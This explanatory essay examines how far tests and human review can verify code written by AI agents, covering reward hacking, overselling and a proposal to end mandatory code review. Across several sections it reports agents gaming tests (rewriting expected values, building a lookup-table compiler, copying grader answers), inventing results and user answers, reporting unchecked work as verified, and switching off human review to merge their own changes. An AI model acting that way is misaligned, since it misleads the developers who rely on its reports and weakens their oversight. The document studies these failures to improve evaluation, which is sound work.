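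In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of how the official fix worked. One task was to make a tool that draws diagrams of code include Python's type labels. The developers' fix added a function named "get_annotation", and the tests tried to load a function with that name, so patches that solved the problem without one failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. For example, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three problems at once, but the task described only one, and patches that correctly fixed that problem failed the tests for the other two.

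These faults result from underdetermination, since the developers wrote the tests with only one of the many possible fixes in front of them. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a later audit of the harder benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, notes that developers write such tests to check a particular change, not to set a standard for every possible solution.

Overly strict tests also make passes harder to interpret. OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible from the description. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only" that the description didn't mention. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from a later version of Django and correctly expected the hidden tests to check the new behaviour. Passing that task is much stronger evidence of what the model had read in training than of its ability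 to work out what a user needs.

In its first audit, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, where the best models' pass rate then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. If the 80.3% and 30% figures are both right, models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least about a tenth of the benchmark. The faults included tests that were too strict and tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so some of those passes may be undeserved.

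### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Experienced developers wrote most of the benchmark tests. The agent wrote the tests for the booking page, so it could have misunderstood the request and built the same misunderstanding into both the page and the tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found a clear case of this in software that simulates how materials bend and stretch. The model Kimi K3 misinterpreted one property of the material and used the wrong interpretation in both its code and the expected results of its tests. The code passed these tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks.

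Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, measured how much faulty code misleads a model that writes tests for it. They gave 11 models descriptions of short programming tasks with correct code, incorrect code or no code, and counted a test as accurate if a known correct program passed it. The share of accurate tests was 73.9% with correct code, 47.1% with incorrect code and about 72% with only the description. Incorrect code therefore made the tests much less accurate, while correct code barely improved them.

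The effect also appeared in code from real projects. Models that saw the correct version wrote tests that caught 13.5% of the bugs, compared with 7.1% for models that saw the faulty version. Those figures come from only 41 cases, because the models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, wrote no correct tests for most of the real code. Newer models are far more capable, but Huang and colleagues found no strong link between how well a model wrote code and how easily wrong code misled it. They recommend giving the model only the description when the code might be wrong.

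Most of the difficulty in writing tests lies in knowing the right answers. When GPT-4 wrote tests from descriptions alone on one set of tasks, 99.3% of its faulty tests had a wrong expected answer, and hardly any had an invalid input. *Coding Triangle* (2025) compared the pass rates of models' programs on the true tests and on tests the models had made. The pass rate on the models' tests was up to 5% higher when a model supplied only the inputs and a correct program supplied the answers, and up to 40% higher when the model supplied the answers as well.

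Current models still write tests that reject correct programs and tests that accept wrong ones, even when they work from a specification without seeing any code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran such tests against a correct program written by people and against wrong programs written by the same model as the tests. The correct program passed 56% of the test sets written by Anthropic's Fable 5, the highest share for any model, but those tests caught only 13% of the wrong programs. GLM-5.2's tests caught 84% of the wrong programs, but the correct program passed only 42% of its test sets. The figures for wrong programs are uncertain because they come from between 7 and 20 projects per model, but none of the four models' tests reliably distinguished correct programs from wrong ones.

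In two studies, having a different model write the tests did not help by itself. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) examined programs that models had repaired after a software library changed, using the library's release notes. Models that misread a release note tended to write tests that agreed with the misreading. Yet on average, tests from the same model let through 16.1% of the wrong repairs, and tests from other models let through 18.7%. Huang and colleagues likewise found that a model's own faulty code misled it less than faulty code from elsewhere. The test writer's ability seems to have mattered more, since GPT-5.6 Luna wrote valid tests for 71 of the 73 repair tasks and the much smaller Qwen3-8B for only 30.

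A good test also helps only if the agent doesn't alter it when the code fails. In another of the materials tasks, Kimi K3 wrote a test with the correct expected value, but its code produced a different number. The model replaced the expected value with a calculation that matched its code. All its tests then passed, but the unchanged code failed three of the five benchmark checks.

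## What happens when AI agents write code to pass the tests

Kimi K3 rewrote a test to match its faulty code, so passing that test was no longer evidence that the code was correct. A test also provides weaker evidence when an agent leaves it unchanged but keeps revising the code until it passes.

Suppose a developer gives an agent 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. On an easy task, each version of the code has an 80% chance of being right and a 5% chance of being wrong but passing the tests anyway. On a hard task, the chances are 2% and 5%. If the agent gets one try at each task, about 92 of the 200 programs pass, and 82 of those (89%) are right. If it keeps trying until it has a passing program for every task, about 94 of the easy programs and 29 of the hard ones are right, which is 61% of the total. The tests are the same in both cases. They reject most first attempts at the hard tasks,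 but an agent with unlimited tries eventually gets a program past them for every hard task, and most of those programs are wrong.

This calculation treats every version as a fresh attempt, but a real agent reads the error message and responds to it. Suppose a test of the clinic's page simulates a phone two time zones to the east and checks that a ten o'clock appointment still appears as ten o'clock. The agent could make the page show the clinic's time to everyone, or it could subtract two hours whenever a phone is set to that zone. Both changes pass the test, but the second doesn't correct the time for patients in any other zone.

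### Exploits, overfitting and false reports

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it was meant to measure. People apply the term to several kinds of behaviour that need different remedies.

In deliberate exploitation, an agent writes code that serves only to get past the check, such as a line that recognises the test patient's name and returns the expected answer. "Deliberate" here describes what the code does and what the agent's recorded reasoning contains, whether or not a model can have intentions. In honest overfitting, an agent writes code to do the actual task but corrects it only in response to test failures, so the code ends up fitting the tests and little else. The two-hour correction could be either, and a reader might need the agent's reasoning to tell which.

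An agent can also leave work unfinished or unchecked and report it as complete. The tests may be good, or nobody may have run them. The clinic's developer gets the wrong impression from the agent's summary.

### The SpecBench experiments

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of large programs. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent has to build a whole program from a written specification. The researchers' reference versions range from about 1,500 lines, for a reader for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines, for the core of an operating system.

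The agent can run the visible tests while it works, and these check one feature at a time. Held-out tests combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check separately that the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a held-out test asks for all of this in a single query. The specification warns that users will combine features, and the reference program passes both sets of tests. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as

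Δ = s_visible − s_held-out,

where each s is the share of tests passed. A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 38 points.

The researchers carried out about 2,000 runs with the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. OpenCode is open source, and they paired it with several models. In each run, a search program repeatedly prompted the agent for a new version and selected which version to build on. Visible scores came close to the maximum in most settings, but held-out scores were often far lower. Claude Code's held-out scores were 43 to 48 points below its visible scores under all three search methods.

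Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. But size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

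More searching did not remove the gap, and the worst cases often grew as the search went on. Zhao and colleagues had seen something similar in earlier work on speeding up code for graphics chips. The difference between the share of programs that improved on the visible measure and the share that improved in real use widened from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. They also had the agent review its own history for signs of gaming whenever its score improved. This cut the rate of reward hacking from 78.5% to 59.1% on the chip tasks, but raised it from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm problems.

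The most extreme case came from a task to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. Codex took the visible test programs, ran them through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

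Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program compared only visible scores, so it chose the table. A developer relying on the same scores would have discarded the version that could compile new programs.

### Whether a gap is evidence of gaming

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap between the visible and held-out scores as reward hacking, reasoning that an agent that had really met the specification would pass both sets of tests. But when the visible score is close to 100%, the gap nearly equals the failure rate on the held-out tests. An agent may fail those tests because it gamed the visible ones, or because it couldn't combine the features, which is harder than building them separately.

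Several of the researchers' results suggest inability rather than deliberate exploitation. Weaker models had larger gaps between visible and held-out test scores than stronger ones, although their visible scores were about the same. The researchers inspected representative programs by hand and found few deliberate exploits. More often, the features worked alone but didn't share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues write that this was not deliberate.

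They also added tests of combined features to the visible set, which should close the gap if agents lack only feedback. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though there were only 11 held-out tests, so each is worth nine points. The gap rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely moved on several others. Agents could apparently build a better database once the visible tests covered combined features, but combining features may have been too hard for them in some of the other programs.

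A compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision is even harder to fit into the researchers' definition. Its developers had used different tests, so it can't have been tailored to SpecBench's visible ones, yet it had a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures involved invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The developers' tests had contained only valid programs. This shows what tests can miss, but "gaming" seems the wrong word for it.

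A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a program works, either. Some of the agents' compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all and failed both sets of tests. SpecBench is therefore strong evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of large programs, but much weaker evidence of how often agents game those tests.

### Watching what agents do

Another way to measure gaming is to record an agent's actions. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) logged every command that 13 models ran and every file they opened during data-processing and programming tasks. Every task could be solved honestly. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a large log file, which takes about eight steps. Instead, it listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of answers meant for the grading program, and copied them in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train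 a small model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, found that the checker never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented scores.

The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The rate was 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which started from the same base model as R1-Zero. R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, while V3's relied mostly on imitating examples. That difference may explain the gap, although their training differed in other ways too.

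Thaman then made the tasks harder without adding any shortcuts. The typical honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. For o3 it rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and for Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%. Each of the smallest increases could be due to chance, but it is unlikely that all 13 rates would rise by chance. In tasks with several linked steps, exploits became much more common at the fifth step, the first whose result the agent could not check.

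Some of these exploits are debatable. o3's instructions didn't rule out using the answer file, and a person who found a ready-made index beside a huge log might well use it. Thaman counts any reading of that folder as an exploit. Where the models' reasoning was visible, 72% of the episodes included an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. The request didn't specify how the agent should get the answer, so the benchmark is again partly measuring underdetermination. The invented accuracy scores are much harder to defend this way.

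METR has found the same link between difficulty and illegitimate successes on longer tasks. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, it reviewed successful runs on tasks that take a person more than eight hours and judged at least 16% of those runs illegitimate.

Cheating can also make a model's ability almost impossible to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had run with the same scaffold. The model's estimated 50% time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gives an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these estimates a reliable measurement.

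The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in exercises where a model has to break into a simulated computer system within set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI analysed sometimes tried to cheat. In one exercise, which was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing system. When AISI later asked models about actions like these, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Hacking exercises may well provoke more cheating than ordinary coding tasks such as building a booking page, so the rates don't carry over to those tasks.

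### Work reported as finished

A false statement in an agent's summary can do as much harm as a gamed test if the developer reads only the summary. The research lab Transluce studied such statements in 8,600 real coding sessions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Most came from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions from open-source developers, and the rest from Transluce's own work.

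Transluce defines overselling as giving the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence supports, when the agent could easily have given an accurate one. An agent oversells if it says the tests pass without having run them. An agent that admits it couldn't test a page isn't overselling, even if the page turns out to be broken.

In one session, an agent had to ask a user sixteen questions about a product and record the answers. The tool for asking was broken and returned sixteen empty replies. The agent invented an answer to each question and saved them all in a file of the user's decisions, which other agents would treat as settled. The user, who had never seen the questions, was confused. In a milder case, an agent listed a new menu link as "verified working" although it couldn't log in to see the page. It had written the link and put the new version online, so it could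 reasonably guess that the link worked, but it reported the guess as something it had checked.

Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. A case was severe if it was flagrant, like the invented answers, or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into use. Transluce also found severe monitor evasion, its term for an agent weakening a check on its work without permission, in 1.9% of sessions. One agent switched off a project's requirement for human review, merged its own changes and then switched it back on.

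If 1.8% of sessions contain severe overselling, a developer who runs ten sessions a day would see a case about every six working days. But the developers in SWE-chat aren't a random sample, and one user's sessions contained almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's unusually detailed review rules gave agents more rules to break. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged the sessions, a second model challenged its severe verdicts, and people reviewed some of the results. Omissions were the easiest problem for Claude to miss, because finding something an agent left out means checking the whole session.

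Overselling is probably more common on work that is hard to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes frequent overselling and suggests that using agents for very difficult or hard-to-check tasks may have made the problem both more common and more visible. This is one person's experience, but it fits Thaman's finding that exploits increased at the step agents couldn't check.

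### Better models on harder tasks

Newer models do not consistently cheat less than older ones. On the fixed set of tasks in Thaman's benchmark, the exploit rate fell from 3.9% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but rose from 6.8% for OpenAI's o1 to 11.8% for o3. GPT-5.6 Sol's record with METR came later still. AISI found no clear relation between a model's capability and its rate of attempted cheating, and suspects that the details of training matter more.

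Meanwhile, people give better models harder work. At the doubling rate that Kinniment and colleagues found, the longest tasks that models can complete become about ten times longer each year. Thaman's figures allow a rough comparison of the effects of better models and harder tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 exploited 1.8% of the hard tasks, less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.9% on the standard ones. For OpenAI's models, the rate was higher for o3 on the hard tasks (19.6%) than for o1 on the standard ones (6.8%).

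Better training can therefore reduce cheating even as tasks get harder, but it hasn't done so at every company. These increases in difficulty are also modest, at about twice as many steps, compared with the move from an hour's work to several days'. A team that upgrades its model and gives it bigger projects can't assume that the old rate of cheating still applies, because the rate could rise or fall.

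### What held-out tests repair, and how they wear out

The clinic's manager could ask the receptionist to pick 100 bookings at random from last month's diary, write down what should have happened with each, and keep the list where the agent can't read it. The agent can't tailor its code to bookings it has never seen, so it would gain nothing from a lookup table or a correction for one time zone. The bookings are a random sample of real use, so the 3/n rule applies again. If the page handles all 100 correctly, the clinic can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of such bookings fail.

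Held-out tests still require someone who knows the right answers, and they don't show whether an agent failed because it gamed the tests or because it couldn't do the task. They also have to stay hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that exposed information about METR's hidden tests when the grading system ran it. Keeping the tests in a separate folder doesn't hide them if the agent's program can read that folder while it runs. Thaman reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs with measures such as removing the grader's files from the agent's workspace and protecting the checking code. The share of tasks the models completed fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

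A test's scores become less reliable as people act on them, even if the agent never sees the test. Suppose the agent produces 20 versions of the page, each of which would handle 80% of all bookings correctly. On 100 held-out bookings, chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. If the versions fail on different bookings, the best of the 20 will score about 87% on average. The clinic would naturally choose that version, but on 100 new bookings its score would fall to about 80%. The first score was too high, though nobody cheated, because the clinic used the same bookings both to choose the version and to judge it.

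The tests lose reliability faster if the clinic tells the agent which bookings failed, because the agent can then correct exactly those cases. Those bookings become visible tests, which can catch the same fault again but can't be used to estimate how many others remain. The clinic can slow this by reporting only a total score and limiting how often anyone runs the tests. For the final decision, it needs bookings that weren't used to choose or correct the page. If someone still keeps a diary, the receptionist can draw a new sample from it each month.

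## Whether people must read and understand the code

Whether people have to read code changes depends on what the reading is for. The receptionist can use a sample of diary bookings to check that the page handles nearly all of them, but this won't reveal that the database still holds the medical details of cancelled visits, because that doesn't make any booking go wrong. Somebody could find this out by reading the code, but the clinic's developer only skimmed the 1,100 lines, and a team that runs several agents may receive changes of that size every day.

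### What review is for

People use "review" to mean at least three jobs. One is finding defects, such as the missing rule against two bookings for the same slot. Another is judging whether the program suits its purpose, which at the clinic requires knowing that new patients need 45 minutes. A third is making sure people can still understand and change the system. If a new law limits how long the clinic may keep records, somebody has to know where the code stores them.

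Formal review began with Michael Fagan's 1976 paper on inspections at IBM, where a group took each program through planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. Most teams now use a lighter form of code review. Bacchelli and Bird studied this practice at Microsoft in 2013 and found that defect-finding was a main reason for it, but most comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent. Czerwonka and colleagues, also writing about Microsoft, concluded in 2015 that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic, and were mainly valuable for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

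*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links review coverage and reviewer expertise to software quality after release. This correlation may exist because careful teams do everything better, but it suggests that review improves quality somewhat, even if individual comments rarely identify a serious bug.

### The proposal to end mandatory review

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at KTH Royal Institute of Technology, proposed that most code should no longer need a human reader. The paper presents no new experiment. Drawing on existing evidence, it argues that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply than people, that human review of agents' code gives no real assurance, and that human review can't keep up with the amount of code agents write. Monperrus proposes that an independent agent review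 each change, and that a person step in only when the agents report uncertainty or the change crosses an explicit risk threshold.

Monperrus keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable, and changes whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has had access to.

That last exception could cover a lot of software. The manager didn't specify how long appointments should be, whether the clinic double-books on purpose or how long it must keep records. An agent would have to notice what was missing before it could call for a person, and in Trinh and colleagues' experiments agents found less than 40% of the gaps in software tasks. The exception is sensible, but someone other than the agent has to decide when it applies.

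### Whether agents can do a reviewer's work

Monperrus supports the first premise with the rise in agents' scores on SWE-bench, from about 1.7% to more than 80%, and with studies in which AI reviewers' comments were comparable to those of trained people. He adds that an agent, unlike any person, can examine the whole file, the tests and the history of every function it touches, then write and test a fix at any hour.

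The two studies of review quality date from 2022 and 2023, so they provide little evidence about current models, which are probably much better. The benchmark scores are weaker evidence than they appear, since stronger tests rejected almost a fifth of the patches that had passed. The benchmarks also measure whether an agent can write a fix, which isn't quite the same skill as judging one.

METR tested how well a pass on this benchmark predicts a reviewer's approval. In a study it published in March 2026, four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, which turned a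 rate of 34% into 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated score, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. An agent could probably have fixed many of those after a comment or two, but METR gave the agents no chance to revise, which human developers normally get. The newest models in the study, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025, and later ones may well do better.

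The study is good evidence that a reviewer notices things the tests miss, but it doesn't show that the reviewer has to be a person, because METR didn't compare the maintainers with an AI reviewer. In the human baseline, the maintainers rejected about a third of the fixes their own projects had accepted, which gives Monperrus some support. They were reviewing old issues without their usual automated checks, which may explain part of this, but human reviewers' judgments evidently vary a lot.

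*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also gives him some support. In popular projects, agents' pull requests contained suspicious security patterns no more often than people's, and needed no more follow-up work per line. Agents differed much more from one another than they did from people. The odds that a project would later undo an agent's change ranged from 0.50 times the odds for people's changes, for the best agent, to 1.31 times, for the worst. However, developers may have given the agents small, well-specified tasks, and human reviewers had examined many of the changes first, so the results could be worse without review.

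### Explanations and understanding

Monperrus finds spreading knowledge the hardest goal to hand to agents. He suggests that agents could write explanations, architectural summaries and updated documentation whenever a change is merged, and that these would be more reliable than a busy colleague's passing remarks. He accepts that teams would lose informal conversations and need pair programming or mentoring to replace them.

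An explanation only helps if somebody understands it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game, a five-by-five variant of noughts and crosses. Some students used an agent that edited their code directly. The rest used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Afterwards, they all answered 12 questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a given line changed. They then had to add features, including a reset button, with only the chatbot to help.

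The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on the questions, which researchers usually call a large effect. They were not much better at adding features, although they started from better code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for how well each student's first version worked, the agent group did worse than the other students at adding features.

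These students had help understanding the code, because the agent showed its edits for approval and summarised what it had done. The seven who approved edits file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, and the six who let edits through automatically answered 62%. Both groups are tiny, and the first group already knew more about web programming. Even so, the first group scored below the chatbot group's average, so reading an agent's edits seems to have taught them less than writing the code would have.

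A student with no stake in a toy game has little reason to study it, and a professional who expects to maintain a system for years might behave differently. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, an old model. But *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found a similar pattern when people used GitHub's Copilot to work on existing code. They performed better on the task but didn't understand the code any better. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension.

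Professional developers interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described knowingly accepting code because it worked and putting off the work of understanding it. The study calls the result "comprehension debt", because the team must either do that work later or face the consequences of not doing it. When one developer had to reorganise such code, they found there was "no way to begin".

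When a bug appeared in code nobody understood, some of those developers had an agent find and repair it, then relied on tests to check the repair. If this always worked, people might not need to understand the code any more than they need to understand the machine instructions their programs turn into, but it doesn't always work yet. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) reports that agents themselves can struggle to understand code. A team that relies on agents for repairs also needs an agent to be available when something breaks, and tests that cover whatever the repair affects.

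### Whether human review gives real assurance

The second premise concerns human review of agent-written code. An agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible, consistent code with a subtle error. According to Monperrus, the reviewer approves it because it looks right, the tests pass, and real scrutiny would take too much effort. The team then wrongly believes that the review is a safeguard.

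Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025. When reviewing finished work, the developers relied on shortcuts such as treating passing tests as a guarantee of correctness, assuming that an agent had followed its plan, and skimming summaries for anything odd. They tended to trust the model when the work was unfamiliar to them. One developer read every line of a feature written in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, thought the lines "looked legit", and released it.

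The developers disagreed about how much of the code they needed to read. One approved every line, because colleagues making decisions about a larger system relied on him to know exactly how his part worked. Another would treat the code as a black box if people reviewed the tests and took full responsibility for them, and if the specification captured everything the product's designers wanted. Those conditions are very demanding, since a team that met them would have closed the intent gap before any code existed.

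These people also kept control in ways other than reviewing. They restricted what an agent could delete, agreed plans with it, and broke the work into pieces small enough to check. They rarely watched it work. Each time they asked for a correction, they felt obliged to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and they mostly gave agents small tasks, so people who delegate a week's work at a time may review quite differently.

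*Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders...* (Kerner, 2026) reports similar results from a larger survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers. 82% reported that developers at their organisation still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But 58% understood the intent of the code without every detail, and another 11% mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools, sponsored the survey and benefits if managers believe that human reviewers can't cope. The figures are also self-reported, which could make the reviews sound more thorough than they were.

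Records of what reviewers did fit Monperrus's account less well. Chen and Stratton, the Harvard economists, compare firms before and after they adopted coding agents, using firms that adopted later or not at all to estimate what would have happened otherwise. In November 2026 they updated the study to cover 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports from the update that after a firm adopted coding agents, reviewers took 58.5% longer over each change once they had started on it, and left 38.6% more comments.

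Reviewers who were only rubber-stamping code would probably not slow down like this. The size of the changes doesn't explain the slowdown, because lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, so the average request grew by only about 6% (1.44/1.357). Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff, who had written days earlier that most teams were rubber-stamping AI code, withdrew the claim because of these results.

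There are reasons not to rely too heavily on these findings. Firms that pay for software to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and the study has no data on outages. Reviewers may also have spent longer because the code was confusing, without understanding it much better. By contrast, *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found that developers on public projects closed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex about ten times faster than those from humans. Some of those developers had presumably asked for the change themselves and knew what to expect, but the speed still raises doubts about how closely they looked.

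The premise is therefore true of only some reviews. A reviewer who skims gives little assurance, but that is a reason to find out which reviewers skim before deciding to do without them.

### Whether review can keep up

The evidence for the third premise is much stronger. In the November version of Chen and Stratton's study, the time from submitting a change to getting it approved rose by 56.1%. Finished work, measured by tasks that firms marked as resolved, rose by only 13.7%, and the economists describe even that increase as borderline. Most firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* reports that in June 2026 a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic said verification, review and security now slowed her team down more than writing code did.

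Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, estimate how strongly human work limits the gains. They found that a rise of about 180% in saved code changes shrank to about 30% in releases. Their estimate of the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, written σ, is 0.25. A low value means that more of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. In the standard formula, output is

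Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where A is AI effort, H is human effort and the equal weights are chosen here for simplicity. With σ = 0.25, ρ is −3. If A and H both start at 1 and AI effort then grows without limit, output rises to 2^(1/3), or about 1.26 times its old level. Unlimited code, in other words, would add about a quarter to what the firm delivers, unless people's share of the work also gets faster or smaller.

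This shows that review is a real bottleneck, but not that removing the reviewers would be safe. Woodruff argues that some of the delay comes from reviewers catching poor changes and sending them back, as they are meant to. Hiring more reviewers isn't a quick remedy, since people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. A firm can speed up approvals by making changes smaller and easier to follow, or by letting more of them through unread. Both lower the average approval time, so a manager looking only at that number couldn't tell which the firm had done.

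Some of the burden of review could go back to whoever submits the change. The 239 practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed were willing to review AI-written code when it had a limited scope, a reason that made sense for the project, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer questions and maintain it. Without these, the reviewer has to work out the reasons for the change and do the checking that the submitter skipped. Agents reduce the effort of submitting such a change but not the effort of reading it.

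Monperrus concludes that reviewing routine changes is no longer worth the effort. Whether that's true depends on how much harm a missed defect would do. Suppose that one change in 100 still has a defect after every automatic check, that a person would find half of those defects, and that each review takes an hour. The team then spends 200 hours for each defect it catches. That is well worth it if the typical defect exposes patients' medical records, but far too much if it's a misplaced button. Reading every change wastes most of the effort, so it's reasonable to review only those above a risk threshold, but someone has to be able to identify them. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents reported that reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer attention.

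### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some safety researchers take nearly the opposite view to Monperrus, at least for work where mistakes are dangerous. They start from the AI researcher Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. The results of crisp tasks can be checked mechanically, as when a programming contest runs each entry against a complete set of tests. It takes judgement to assess the results of fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether an essay is persuasive or an experiment supports its conclusion.

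Most software has to meet requirements that nobody wrote down, including how secure, fast and reliable it should be and what to give up when these conflict. Judging whether the code does what people wanted is therefore a fuzzy task, even when each test gives a clear pass or fail. The task is crisp in programming contests, which supply a checker, and in some other cases, such as reconstructing an old video game byte for byte.

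A common reply is that nobody has to get this right the first time, because the team can run the software, see what goes wrong, and have the agent fix it. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described stages of automation in which people gradually shift from asking whether anyone read the code to asking what information the model lacked. He placed Anthropic at the third stage and himself at the fourth. Every stage includes automated review, and he warned against advancing before people have some reason to trust the checks.

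Repeated correction works only on errors that someone or something detects. Suppose a program has 100 errors, and tests and users can detect 80 of them. Each round of fixes removes half of the remaining detectable errors but introduces two new errors, and on average one in five of the new errors is also undetectable by tests and users. After ten rounds, only about three detectable errors are left, but the number of undetectable ones has risen from 20 to 24. People watching the tests see rapid improvement, and someone who reads the code may be the only person able to notice the errors that tests and users miss.

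People are less likely to notice an error when it gives them the result they hoped for. Suppose the clinic asks an agent for a script that measures whether reminder emails reduce missed appointments, and the script wrongly counts late cancellations as kept appointments. The manager will probably ask someone to look into a disappointing result, but will be pleased with a large improvement and buy more reminders. The same thing can happen in AI safety research, where a scoring mistake might make a weak method look effective, and a company might then rely on it when releasing a model.

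The usual reply is that such errors come to light once the software is in use, and often they do. Errors in much of the booking page would show up within days, when two patients turn up for the same doctor. This is less reassuring when the fault is silent, as with the stored medical details, or when the first visible failure is a disaster. The case for understanding the code is therefore much stronger for a hospital's drug-dosing software or a laboratory's safety tests than for a restaurant's website.

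The argument's weakest point is its assumption that people who read code will find what the checks missed. Czerwonka and colleagues' conclusion about deep errors applied to human-written code, and agents' code is longer and no easier to follow. Supporters accept that understanding is not enough by itself. They claim that a person's understanding is one of the few checks independent of the agent, whereas documentation by the same agent can repeat its mistakes. They also argue that anyone who wants to replace human understanding with automatic checks should first show that those checks find the same problems. This demand is fair, but it should apply to human review too, because nobody has shown that a tired reviewer finds those problems.

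### A page that passes every check

Suppose nobody has read the code for the clinic's page, but the page handles all 100 held-out bookings correctly, passes every test its agent wrote, and passes a second model's review. The bookings are good evidence that the page rarely fails in ordinary use, and reading the code would add little to that evidence.

On Monperrus's account, a routine change with this record can go live. The agent added a box for medical details and let patients cancel without a password, so the booking page falls under Monperrus's exceptions for high-risk and regulated code, even though the manager's request sounded routine. The risk came from choices the agent made after the request, and an agent that saw nothing unusual in those choices might not report any uncertainty.

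A rule based on what the code touches would work better. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that changes to payments, permissions or database structure should go to an engineer responsible for that area, whoever wrote them. Under this rule, the booking page would go to an engineer however confident the agents were, because it adds a database table and a way of identifying patients.

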